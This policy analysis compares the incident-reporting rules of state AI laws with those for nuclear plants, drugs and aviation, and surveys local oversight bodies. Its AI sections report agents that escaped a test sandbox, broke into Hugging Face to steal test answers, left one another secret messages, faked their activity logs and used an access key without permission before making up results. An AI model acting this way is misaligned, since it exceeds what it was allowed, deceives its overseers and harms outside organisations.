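The FRONTIER Act that followed was narrower. Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum that state laws could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Democrats take over both chambers in January with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to stop a bill that simply overrides state laws, but not to pass a federal minimum over Republican opposition, since most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump can veto any that pass.

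The state laws stand for now. If a federal floor does pass, someone will have to decide which state laws are "more protective". California requires no audit, so a federal audit duty would go further than its law, but its ban on misleading statements might go further than the federal one. Comparing the laws duty by duty would let each state keep its stronger rules. If each statute were judged as a whole, California could lose its publication duty because it doesn't require audits.

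## Deciding which incidents must be reported, and to whom

California requires frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, and New York and Illinois will from January. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that the law didn't require a report. All three legislatures defined a reportable incident so narrowly that a company could lose control of hundreds of AI agents without meeting the definition.

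Besides defining a reportable incident, a drafter has to choose the trigger (the moment the clock starts), the deadline, who receives the report, and how much of it the public can read. Nuclear and drug regulators have made very different choices.

### Nuclear plants report within hours

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office heard about it at 7:45. The next year the commission began requiring plant operators to phone its operations centre soon after a serious event. The rule has long set different deadlines for different kinds of event, though Trump's order to rewrite the commission's regulations may change the details.

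| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | 1 hour |
| The reactor shuts down automatically while running | 4 hours |
| A fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job | 8 hours |
| Written report on most of these events | 60 days |

Most of these events harm nobody. An automatic shutdown usually means that the protection system worked, but several in one year can be a sign that the plant is badly run. Because the first call comes so early, the operator can withdraw it if later analysis shows that the event didn't meet the definition. In the written report, the operator has to explain the causes, what could have happened, what it is fixing, and whether anything similar had happened before.

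The commission's guidance also makes it hard to gain time by passing a problem slowly up the hierarchy. The 60 days start when a technician sees the problem, even if a supervisor doesn't look at it until later.

The commission posts most notices on its website, usually by the next working day, with the plant's name and a short description but no security details. A neighbour reading one may not know how much to worry, so since 1990 regulators have also had an international severity scale from 1 to 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were 7s.

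The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale covers the loss of safety protections as well as radiation, so an event that hurt nobody can reach level 3, as the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse did. Early ratings can be badly wrong, though. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4 and raised it to 7 a month later.

### Drug regulators get too many reports

A company that sells a drug in the United States has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious side effect that isn't on the label, even if it doubts the drug was the cause. Doctors and patients can also send reports, but they rarely have to. The FDA's public database now holds tens of millions of reports.

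Anyone can search the database of drug side effects, but few people can interpret it, because some reports are duplicates and many describe people who were already ill and might have got worse anyway. The database also doesn't show how many people took each drug, and most side effects are never reported to it. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported.

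Nobody can calculate a drug's risk from such data, so analysts look for side effects that turn up unusually often among a drug's reports:

proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the side effect ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose 5% of the reports on a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports on other drugs. That ratio of 5 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug multiplies the risk by five, because a news story or a lawsuit could have prompted people to report that particular problem. The FDA also publishes a quarterly list of the possible problems it is looking into, which is much shorter for the public to read than the reports themselves.

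Drug companies must report dangerous reactions during trials as well. They have seven days if the reaction was unexpected, was fatal or life-threatening, and may have been caused by the drug. In 2016 Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA checked 160 urgent reports from cancer drug trials and found that only 22 were informative. The agency's cancer office had been receiving more than 17,000 such reports a year. The FDA had told companies in 2010 to send only cases with some evidence that the drug was responsible, but many kept sending nearly everything, probably because regulators seldom punish a company for reporting too much.

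### What the state AI laws require

The three state laws define a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

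Only the deception clause applies before anyone gets hurt. If a criminal gang stole a model's weights but hadn't used them yet, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful then. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a broader definition in its whistleblower chapter, which counts tampering with weights if it damages property.

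| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it decides an incident has happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | When it has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
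| Individual reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt | Exempt |
| First yearly summary | 2027 | 2028 | By 2029, in the text the Senate passed |

The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms the Illinois act's 72-hour deadline. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

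The reports can be very short. Developers give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. On the forms, they also state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to, and none of the laws requires anything like the nuclear operator's 60-day analysis of causes.

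Developers and the public can submit reports through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The yearly summaries will contain only anonymised totals. There are so few large developers that readers will probably guess the company if the state describes an incident in any detail, but without that detail they will learn little more than how many incidents were reported.

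### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

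| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident, makes repairs and lets testing resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without saying whose agents were responsible |
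| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |
| August 10 | A state official tells legislators that the incident wasn't reportable |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used accounts on four other services and that it was notifying the owners.

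#### Checking it against the definitions

Nobody was killed or injured, so the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control didn't apply, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents. The damage was far below $1 billion. That left the clause on deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published soon after the disclosure, goes through that clause's conditions.

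They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass a test with stolen answers, but the public didn't yet know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The statute excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, although KQED describes it as expressly excluding this kind of evaluation. The incident arguably fell outside that exception because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

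California reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The evidence changed two weeks later. According to Mission Local, METR's report described agents that left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". A regulator could reasonably decide on this evidence that the deception clause applied,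 though catastrophic risk would still be arguable.

It is strange that the state needed an outside investigation to find out whether it was entitled to a report, and that the investigation happened only because OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI also set the scope, so the investigators covered only June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

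Other definitions would have worked better. New York's 2025 law, before the legislature replaced it, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as Willkie (2025) quotes it. A company could still have disputed whether the evidence was demonstrable, but the law wouldn't have required an injury or proof of deception. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

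The EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model within five days, then send regular updates and a final report. That looks like a better fit than the American definitions, although a company might argue that the Code doesn't cover a research model it never meant to release. The reports are also confidential.

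The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has the same gap as the state laws. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example when they introduced it on July 23, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft dated from July 13, before anyone had announced the break-in.

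### Cases that came out late

There were other cases besides Hugging Face. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, company officials had known about it and decided not to publish, and OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident. OpenAI also admitted an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it.

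Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The attorney general's subpoena, which preceded the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, was a slower way to get facts that an incident report could have contained.

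Other developers also reported incidents late. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of their systems gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those cases or the wiki. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* includes the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported incidents months after the fact. Current law gives the public no way to tell whether companies that have published nothing had no incidents or kept quiet about them.

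#### OpenAI's own rules

On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will decide what to disclose when a model acts against its instructions or goals. Any employee can flag a case. Safety staff then investigate and put it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Target for publication |
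|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed date |

OpenAI published six cases with the framework, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates the company discovered them. Staff had known about some since May 25, 114 days before publication. In one of those, a model used an access key without permission after finding it exposed online, then made up the figures it had failed to retrieve.

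The framework improves on deciding case by case, and OpenAI has said it will publish reports before it has fully fixed the behaviour, which should shorten the wait. But the company still decides what the public hears, and the deadlines are backwards, because cases that need a large investigation have none. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face case would have been one of these. A nuclear operator has one hour to report an emergency and 60 days to explain it. OpenAI could likewise publish a short notice of a serious case at once and the analysis later.

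### Newsom's order and the recommendations

Governor Newsom's executive order of September 18 asked experts to propose changes to state law within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four proposals. One would widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover cases where a developer loses control of its models, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in. The others concern auditors working inside companies, outside checks on safety documents, and an emergency shutoff for models.

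The recommendations were due on November 16. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session, a possibility Newsom had raised in an interview.

Governor Newsom published the panel's recommendations on November 18. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel wants California to widen the range of incidents companies must report and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. It also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company hasn't reported. Newsom did not call a special session with the announcement, but legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento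 on December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, says he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law.

The new definition matters far more than the new deadline. Under the present definition, OpenAI had a strong argument that it didn't need to report the Hugging Face break-in, and cutting the deadline to 48 hours would not have changed that.

### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold risks flooding the regulator with reports, as happened with cancer drug trials. So far, though, the AI laws have clearly set the threshold too high, which risks leaving incidents unreported. Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to file reports than medicine does. If ten developers each reported 80 cases a year, roughly the number of times OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents, the state would get 800 reports, less than a twentieth of the number the FDA's cancer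 office received.

The number of reports could grow quickly as companies run more agents. The rule could treat all actions that share a cause as one incident, so that 17,000 wiki posts don't require 17,000 reports. In 2000 the nuclear regulator, the NRC, dropped some kinds of report that it had found little use for and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report whatever is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety measures. That is the right aim, but "unexpected" is a weak legal test, since a company could say that nothing its models did had surprised it. It would be safer to list observable events and let the agency add or remove them by regulation, a power Arnold and Llerena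 also favour giving agencies.

A drafter could combine these ideas in a rule with three levels.

| Event | Deadline | Recipient | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to life, or a model still active inside somebody else's systems | 24 hours | The state, an emergency or law enforcement agency, and the owner of the systems | Short notice naming the developer, once the danger has passed |
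| A model gets out of its test environment, enters outside systems without permission or disables monitoring, or someone steals its weights | 72 hours | The state and any organisation affected | Short notice within two weeks, and a full report within 60 days |
| A similar attempt that the safeguards stopped | Every three months | The state | Number of cases for each company |

The incidents in the middle row would be reportable whether or not they caused harm, and whether they happened in a test or in ordinary use. The company could delay a notice that would reveal an unfixed software flaw. The full report should answer questions like those Arnold and Llerena wanted answered after the Hugging Face incident, such as how the company detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what safeguards it would add before testing again. The state would also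 need the power to demand documents when the answers lack detail.

The law should require developers to notify victims, which none of the three state laws does. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after it made the connection, but another company might wait for its lawyers' advice.

The reporting deadline should run from when any employee has good reason to believe that a listed event has happened. OpenAI says the people who led its response on July 5 didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in late May. With a 72-hour deadline and a trigger like the nuclear one, a report would have been due about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A state official might not have understood the report or acted on it. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it, and that alone might have brought the team's observation to the people deciding whether to resume testing.

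Companies may also delay a report because they fear it will be used against them in court. Aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers and published them without names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

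Frontier AI has too few developers for anonymous reporting to work, but a state could still promise not to seek penalties based on a developer's prompt report of an attempted break-in that safeguards stopped. The promise shouldn't cover successful break-ins, because victims may need the evidence, or companies that report only after a journalist contacts them.

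## How existing local oversight bodies work

Even when a state collects prompt and honest incident reports, the people who live with a hazard may have nobody to question about it. Local oversight bodies exist to ask those questions. France set up its first in 1977, so there are nearly fifty years of experience to judge.

Local oversight bodies differ greatly in funding and rights. The French nuclear commissions, a citizens' council in Alaska, a panel of experts at a California nuclear plant and the American committees for chemical emergencies can all ask questions and give advice. One California county can also require a refinery to change how it operates.

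### Who sits on them, and who pays

The French commissions grew out of protest against a nuclear plant at Fessenheim, in Alsace. Residents and councillors failed to stop the plant but got a body to monitor it. Other sites copied the idea, with encouragement from the prime minister in 1981 (Baudé, Gadbois and colleagues, 2009, *Local Liaison Committees and National Association of Local Liaison Committees*). A law of June 2006 made a commission compulsory at nuclear sites, and a 2015 law required each one to hold at least one public meeting a year. There are now 35 commissions.

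The president of the council of the département, an area roughly like a county, sets up the commission and either chairs it or picks another elected official to do so. Politicians hold most of the seats. Environmental groups, trade unions, medical bodies, businesses and independent experts share the rest. The operator and the regulator attend but can't vote. Baudé and colleagues counted about 60 members at Golfech and 120 at Nogent-sur-Seine.

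The operator must give the commission the information it needs, and the commission can order its own studies and measure radioactivity around the site. Its members can join an inspection only if the operator agrees, according to the 2022 report of ASN, the nuclear regulator that ASNR replaced in 2025. Some operators do agree, and members of the Blayais commission took part in a major inspection of their local plant in June 2025, according to ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026). The government has to consult a commission on any project that needs a public inquiry, but the commission's advice isn't binding.

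In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Later that year, towns, fishing groups and Alaska Native organisations formed the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. In February 1990 the council signed a contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and its tanker terminal at Valdez. Alyeska agreed to fund the council for as long as oil flows through the pipeline, to respect its independence and to give it the same access to the terminal as government regulators have.

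Congress required a council of this kind in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and allowed the existing Alaskan council to fill the role. Under the act, an operator that rejects a recommendation from one of the councils it describes must give its reasons in writing within five days. Eighteen local organisations choose the Alaskan council's directors, who are unpaid, but the council has paid staff and hires its own scientists.

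A 1988 settlement between Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the state of California created the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. PG&E had spent billions more than planned on its nuclear station near San Luis Obispo, and the two sides disagreed over how much its customers should pay. The committee has three members with nuclear expertise. The governor, the state attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one. Members are paid, visit the plant regularly, read its records and hold three public meetings a year. PG&E must answer their recommendations in writing but doesn't have to accept them.

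The 1986 chemical reporting law created the most common kind of local oversight body, the local emergency planning committee. Each governor appoints a state commission, which divides the state into districts and names a committee for each. Members must include elected officials and representatives of the police, firefighters, hospitals, journalists, community groups and the plants the law covers. The committee must write an emergency plan and review it every year. Plants must answer its requests for information. The local fire department can inspect the plants, but the committee has no right to enter them. Congress gave the committees no regular budget.

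| | French commissions | Alaskan council | Diablo Canyon committee | Emergency planning committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many | 35 | 1 | 1 | About 3,000 |
| Legal basis | Laws of 2006 and 2015 | Contract with Alyeska, recognised under federal law | 1988 settlement, reinforced by a 2022 state law | 1986 federal law |
| Who appoints | President of the département council | 18 local organisations | Three state officials | State commission |
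| Who sits | Mostly elected officials | Fishing, Native, environmental, business and town representatives | Three nuclear experts | Officials, emergency services, media, residents, plants |
| Budget | About €1.3 million a year from the state for all 35 and their federation, plus local money | About $4 million a year from Alyeska | Roughly $1 million a year from PG&E's customers | None guaranteed |
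| Access to documents | Yes, by law | Yes, by contract | Yes | Yes, for planning |
| Access to the site | Inspections, if the operator agrees | Same as regulators | Regular visits | Fire department only |
| What the operator must do with advice | Nothing | Give reasons for refusing, under the model in the 1990 act | Reply in writing | Nothing |

The Alaskan council gets well over twice as much money as the French state spends on all 35 of its commissions.

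### What the French commissions have changed

In France, the local commission for Gravelines, a nuclear plant on the Channel coast, asked what an oil spill at sea would do to the plant's supply of cooling water. The operator hadn't protected the intake against oil, and in 2004 it installed floating barriers. People who thought about the whole coast, including its shipping, were more likely to ask this question than an inspector checking whether the plant followed its rules.

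In November 2005, two transformers exploded and two more caught fire at Blayais, near Bordeaux. The transformers contained pyranol, an oil that can release dioxins when it burns. The operator told the commission's president about the fire, but the commission's office learned little more until five hours after the explosions, when it received a press release saying there was no danger.

The next day, the plant's own staff health and safety committee sent more information, including that the room had held 1,200 litres of pyranol. A commission member from the regional fire service confirmed that dioxins could have escaped. The commission then looked up the rules and found that France had banned this type of transformer in 1987 and required the removal of existing ones by 2010. It wrote to the plant and the local authorities. In December the staff committee revealed that the operator planned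 to install replacements of the same type from two other plants. The regulator refused, and the operator fitted transformers without pyranol.

The commission admitted in its own account that it was hard to say how much difference it had made. The regulator could have refused without prompting. But the commission's letters put the ban on record before the replacement, and the staff committee trusted the commission with facts that management hadn't volunteered.

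The best evidence that a local oversight body can achieve a lot on a small budget comes from Valduc, a military nuclear site near Dijon with its own information body. Members wanted to know how much tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, the site had released in the past, but the French Atomic Energy Commission, which runs the site, wouldn't give a proper answer. Because lichen absorbs tritium and lives for a long time, they paid a German university laboratory 27,000 francs, a little over €4,000, to test 14 lichen samples. The results, published in 2001, showed more tritium near the site and downwind of it.

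The Atomic Energy Commission handed over its records only after the scientist who had led the study published further work in 2005 and newspapers covered it. The records showed releases of about 100 grams in 1975, compared with about one gram a year more recently. The local body needed its own measurement, four more years and press coverage to get figures that the operator had all along.

Baudé and colleagues also interviewed commission members about their failures. Members complained that the operator and the regulator too often ignored their letters, and that people listened only after a fire or a flood, or when members would "bang their fist on the table".

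These cases show what a commission can do, but they are weak evidence of what a typical one does. Baudé and colleagues worked with the commissions' national association, ANCCLI. Local commissions wrote the case studies themselves and were unlikely to choose years in which nothing happened.

ANCCLI's own survey doesn't fill that gap, because it asked whether people liked ANCCLI's services, not whether any plant had become safer. *Bilan d’ensemble qualitatif de la mise en œuvre du programme d’action*, which covers ANCCLI's work in 2019, reports answers from 68 of the 228 people asked. They gave ANCCLI's safety course 9.2 out of 10, and more than 80% were satisfied with its working groups. The regulator that funds ANCCLI approved the questionnaire. Only nine respondents were elected officials, although politicians hold most of the seats on the commissions. The commissions that didn't answer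 were mainly at small sites, where ANCCLI says commissions do less.

### Volunteers, borrowed experts and a missing tax

The French commissions depend on more than 3,000 unpaid volunteers. Some members spend their own money on the work, according to Baudé and colleagues, and few people have both the technical knowledge and the free time to join. ANCCLI and the regulator listed the need for a new generation of participants among the problems still to solve in their joint statement for the law's anniversary, *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026).

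The people who know most about a nuclear plant usually work for its owner, so volunteers may have to learn from them. ANCCLI's *2024 Rapport d'activités* (2025) describes a sharp rise in online briefings for members, on subjects such as falsified parts, storm damage and the lifespan of reactors. To provide them quickly, ANCCLI relied on partners including the regulator, the national waste agency and EDF, which runs the power stations.

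It is reasonable for EDF to brief commission members, since it knows its own reactors, but they may come to see problems as EDF does and not ask what the briefing left out. Commissions have some protection against this because ANCCLI keeps a panel of independent scientists, and several commissions use university or campaigners' laboratories. But in the 2019 survey, only half of the 16 commission officers who replied said they drew on local expertise of that kind.

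Better protection would cost money. A 2006 French law allowed commissions with their own legal status, about ten of them, to receive a share of the tax on nuclear installations, but they have never received it. Some years later, the government told parliament that it hadn't applied the provision because it was too complex, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. ASN, the nuclear safety regulator, regularly asked the government to apply it.

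| Year | State money for the commissions and ANCCLI |
|---|---|
| 2011 | €0.6 million |
| 2012 | €1 million |
| 2018 | About €1 million |
| 2022 | About €1.25 million |
| 2025 | €1.3 million |

In a 2011 question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy cited ANCCLI's estimate that a commission needed €150,000 a year to work properly. Another deputy quoted the same estimate in a question on the Assemblée's website after the commissions' national conference in December 2025. That would come to about €5 million for all the commissions. The second deputy put their current funding of €1.3 million at 0.22% of what the nuclear tax raised in 2024. ANCCLI would benefit from funding at the level it estimates, but the estimate hasn't risen in 14 years, so it has fallen in real terms.

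Few members of the public pay attention to the commissions' work. ASN reported that in 2023 most commissions had a website or a few pages on another organization's site, and about twenty published a newsletter. In December 2024 the five commissions along the Loire met to discuss, among other things, how to improve their relations with the public. Low attendance at an annual meeting can mean that people trust the plant or that they have given up, and the figures don't show which.

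### When the regulator absorbed its technical institute

Until the end of 2024, France had two separate public bodies for nuclear safety. ASN made the decisions, and IRSN did the research and gave technical advice. IRSN agreed in 2003 to support the commissions. It published its opinions, so a commission could see where the experts had been more worried than ASN's decision suggested.

The French government merged the nuclear safety regulator with its technical expert body to speed up the building of new reactors. ANCCLI (2024), the national association of local information commissions, objected that the bill was rushed. The bill also left the rules on publishing expert opinions to the new authority's internal regulations, which the authority could change in private. One clause would have let whoever requested an opinion set the conditions for publishing it. The bill didn't mention the commissions.

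ANCCLI asked for full publication of inspection letters and expert reports, at least three months for consultations on important decisions, two seats on each group of outside experts, an ethics committee, and nine commissioners instead of five. Parliament passed the law in May 2024, and ASNR opened in January 2025. It has an ethics committee but only five commissioners.

By its own account, ASNR hasn't so far behaved as ANCCLI feared. It says that it publishes its expert opinions, trains commission members and answers their technical questions, and in June 2026 it published a plan for dialogue with the public. But two years is too short a test. The more lasting loss is that a commission that doubts a decision now has to seek a second opinion from the organisation that made it.

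ANCCLI gets most of its money from the regulator, but it still published 18 pages of objections to a reform of that regulator. This counts against the common suspicion that funding keeps critics quiet.

### Alaska: an operator that pays its critics

Alyeska can't simply end its contract with the Alaskan council, but the two sides renegotiate the amount it pays every three years, which still puts some pressure on the council. The Coast Guard decides each year whether to recertify the council, based on whether it represents the region and serves the purposes of the 1990 act. This review doesn't measure whether the council has made oil shipping safer.

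The best-documented change concerns tug escorts. The 1990 act required two vessels to escort each single-hulled tanker through the sound in case it lost power or steering. The requirement would have covered fewer and fewer ships as companies switched to double-hulled tankers. The council campaigned to keep the escorts, and in 2010 Congress extended the requirement to double-hulled tankers.

In 1999, the political scientist George Busenberg compared two of the council's technical disputes. The earlier one was over how much benzene the terminal added to the air in Valdez. The council and Alyeska each paid for research, and each rejected the other's findings. The later one was over the risk of tanker accidents. For that dispute, the council, the shipping companies, the state and the Coast Guard hired one research team and supervised it together.

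The joint study, finished in 1996, estimated that changes made since the Exxon Valdez spill had already cut the risk of another spill by 75%, and that further measures could reduce the remaining accidents by 68%. These estimates came from a model, not from counts of spills, but the parties acted on them because they had all accepted the method beforehand. For example, they stationed a more powerful tug where the sound meets the open sea.

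Two disputes are a small sample, and the parties may have cooperated more easily on tugs because nobody wanted another Exxon Valdez. The lesson is still plausible, but it depends on the council having a budget, because without one it could only have commented on someone else's study.

The council's worst failure came out in 2022. Heavy snow that winter damaged vents on the roofs of the terminal's oil storage tanks and let flammable vapour escape. Employees had also been bringing safety concerns to the council, which hired Billie Garde, a lawyer with long experience of whistleblower cases. Her April 2023 report described unacceptable safety risks at the terminal and a workforce that had lost confidence in how managers dealt with problems.

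The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council had staff in Valdez and the same access to the oil terminal as regulators, but it hadn't noticed how far safety there had slipped. Site access doesn't reveal budget cuts, postponed maintenance or employees' fear of speaking up. People inside Alyeska, the terminal's operator, knew about these problems, and once they came forward, the council had the money to investigate properly.

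### Diablo Canyon: expertise without much effect

The Diablo Canyon committee's members can read engineering reports themselves, so they don't need EDF-style briefings. Opponents of the plant object that people with that knowledge have usually spent their careers close to the nuclear industry. Both points are fair, and a three-person panel has no room for a fisherman or a union representative who might ask different questions.

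It is hard to name a physical change at the plant that happened because of the committee. PG&E often agrees with the committee's recommendations, but many of them concern procedures, training and maintenance schedules, and no outsider has studied what difference they made. The committee may have quietly prevented problems, but the only real evidence is its own annual reports, which aren't enough to determine its effect.

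The committee missed a serious fault. During a test in October 2009, operators found that they couldn't open certain valves from the control room. The reactor would have needed those valves to keep its core cool after some accidents. Engineers had changed the valve settings about a year and a half earlier, and the plant had run with the fault ever since, while the committee kept up its visits. The company's checks and the federal inspectors had missed the fault too, so this shows the limits of occasional visits more than a failing by the three experts.

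The committee's most important effect may be yet to come. For more than thirty years PG&E only had to respond to the committee, but a critical report could now lead to the plant's closure. In 2022 California's legislature decided to let the plant run for up to five years past its planned closing date, and it asked the committee to review earthquake risks and postponed maintenance. If the committee's reports lead the state's utility regulator to conclude that the necessary upgrades would cost too much, the regulator can restore the earlier closing date.

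### Emergency planning committees: data and no budget

Researchers at George Washington University, working for the EPA, surveyed the emergency planning committees in 1994 and judged about a fifth of them inactive. The EPA surveyed them again in 1999 and 2008. Many committees complained that they lacked money and members, and most heard little from the public. Conditions are probably worse than the surveys suggest, since a committee that has stopped meeting is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

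The system has worked both very well and very badly in the Kanawha Valley, around Charleston, West Virginia, which has one of the country's densest clusters of chemical plants. In June 1994 the local committee persuaded the companies to explain their worst possible accidents to residents at a public event called Safety Street, five years before federal law required such plants to file worst-case scenarios. Managers used a map to show residents how far a gas cloud would travel.

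In August 2008 an explosion at a Bayer pesticide plant in the valley killed two workers. In 2011 the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, recommended that local officials set up their own inspection programme, modelled on one in California, but they did not. In January 2014 a Freedom Industries tank leaked a coal-cleaning chemical into the Elk River, just upstream of the area's drinking water intake. Officials told about 300,000 people not to drink or wash with their tap water.

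Freedom Industries had listed the chemical in a report to the authorities less than a year before the leak. The committee was entitled to that report, but nobody had made a plan for a leak, even though the locations of the river and the water intake were publicly known. The right people had the information that a publication duty is meant to provide, but they lacked the staff to study it and the power to do anything about the tank.

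In April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The company had reported its stock of ammonium nitrate, but the local firefighters had no plan for a fire that reached it.

### Contra Costa County: a local body that can give orders

The Californian model was Contra Costa County, east of San Francisco, which has several oil refineries. The county passed an Industrial Safety Ordinance in December 1998 after a series of accidents that decade, including a 1993 acid release in the city of Richmond that led more than 20,000 people to seek medical care. Richmond later adopted its own version for the plants within its limits.

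The ordinance works through the county's health department, which employs engineers for the purpose and charges the plants fees to pay for them. The main steps are:

1. The plant analyses its hazards and writes a safety plan, which the public can read and comment on.
2. Where feasible, it has to choose designs that remove a danger instead of controlling it, such as storing less of a toxic substance.
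3. County engineers audit the plant at least every three years. They look at documents and equipment, and they interview workers.
4. If they find a fault, the plant has to correct it. It can appeal to the elected county supervisors.
5. After a major accident, the plant has to investigate the underlying causes and report them to the county.

An early test came within weeks, when a fire killed four workers at the Tosco refinery in February 1999. Under pressure from the county, Tosco shut the whole refinery and let outside consultants review its safety before restarting. None of the advisory committees described above has achieved anything similar.

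The county's figures show fewer serious accidents in the years after the ordinance, but it is hard to tell whether the ordinance caused the drop. The handful of plants it covers have few such accidents in any year, and refineries elsewhere were also changing. In 2017 California drew on the county's rules when it adopted safety rules for all its refineries.

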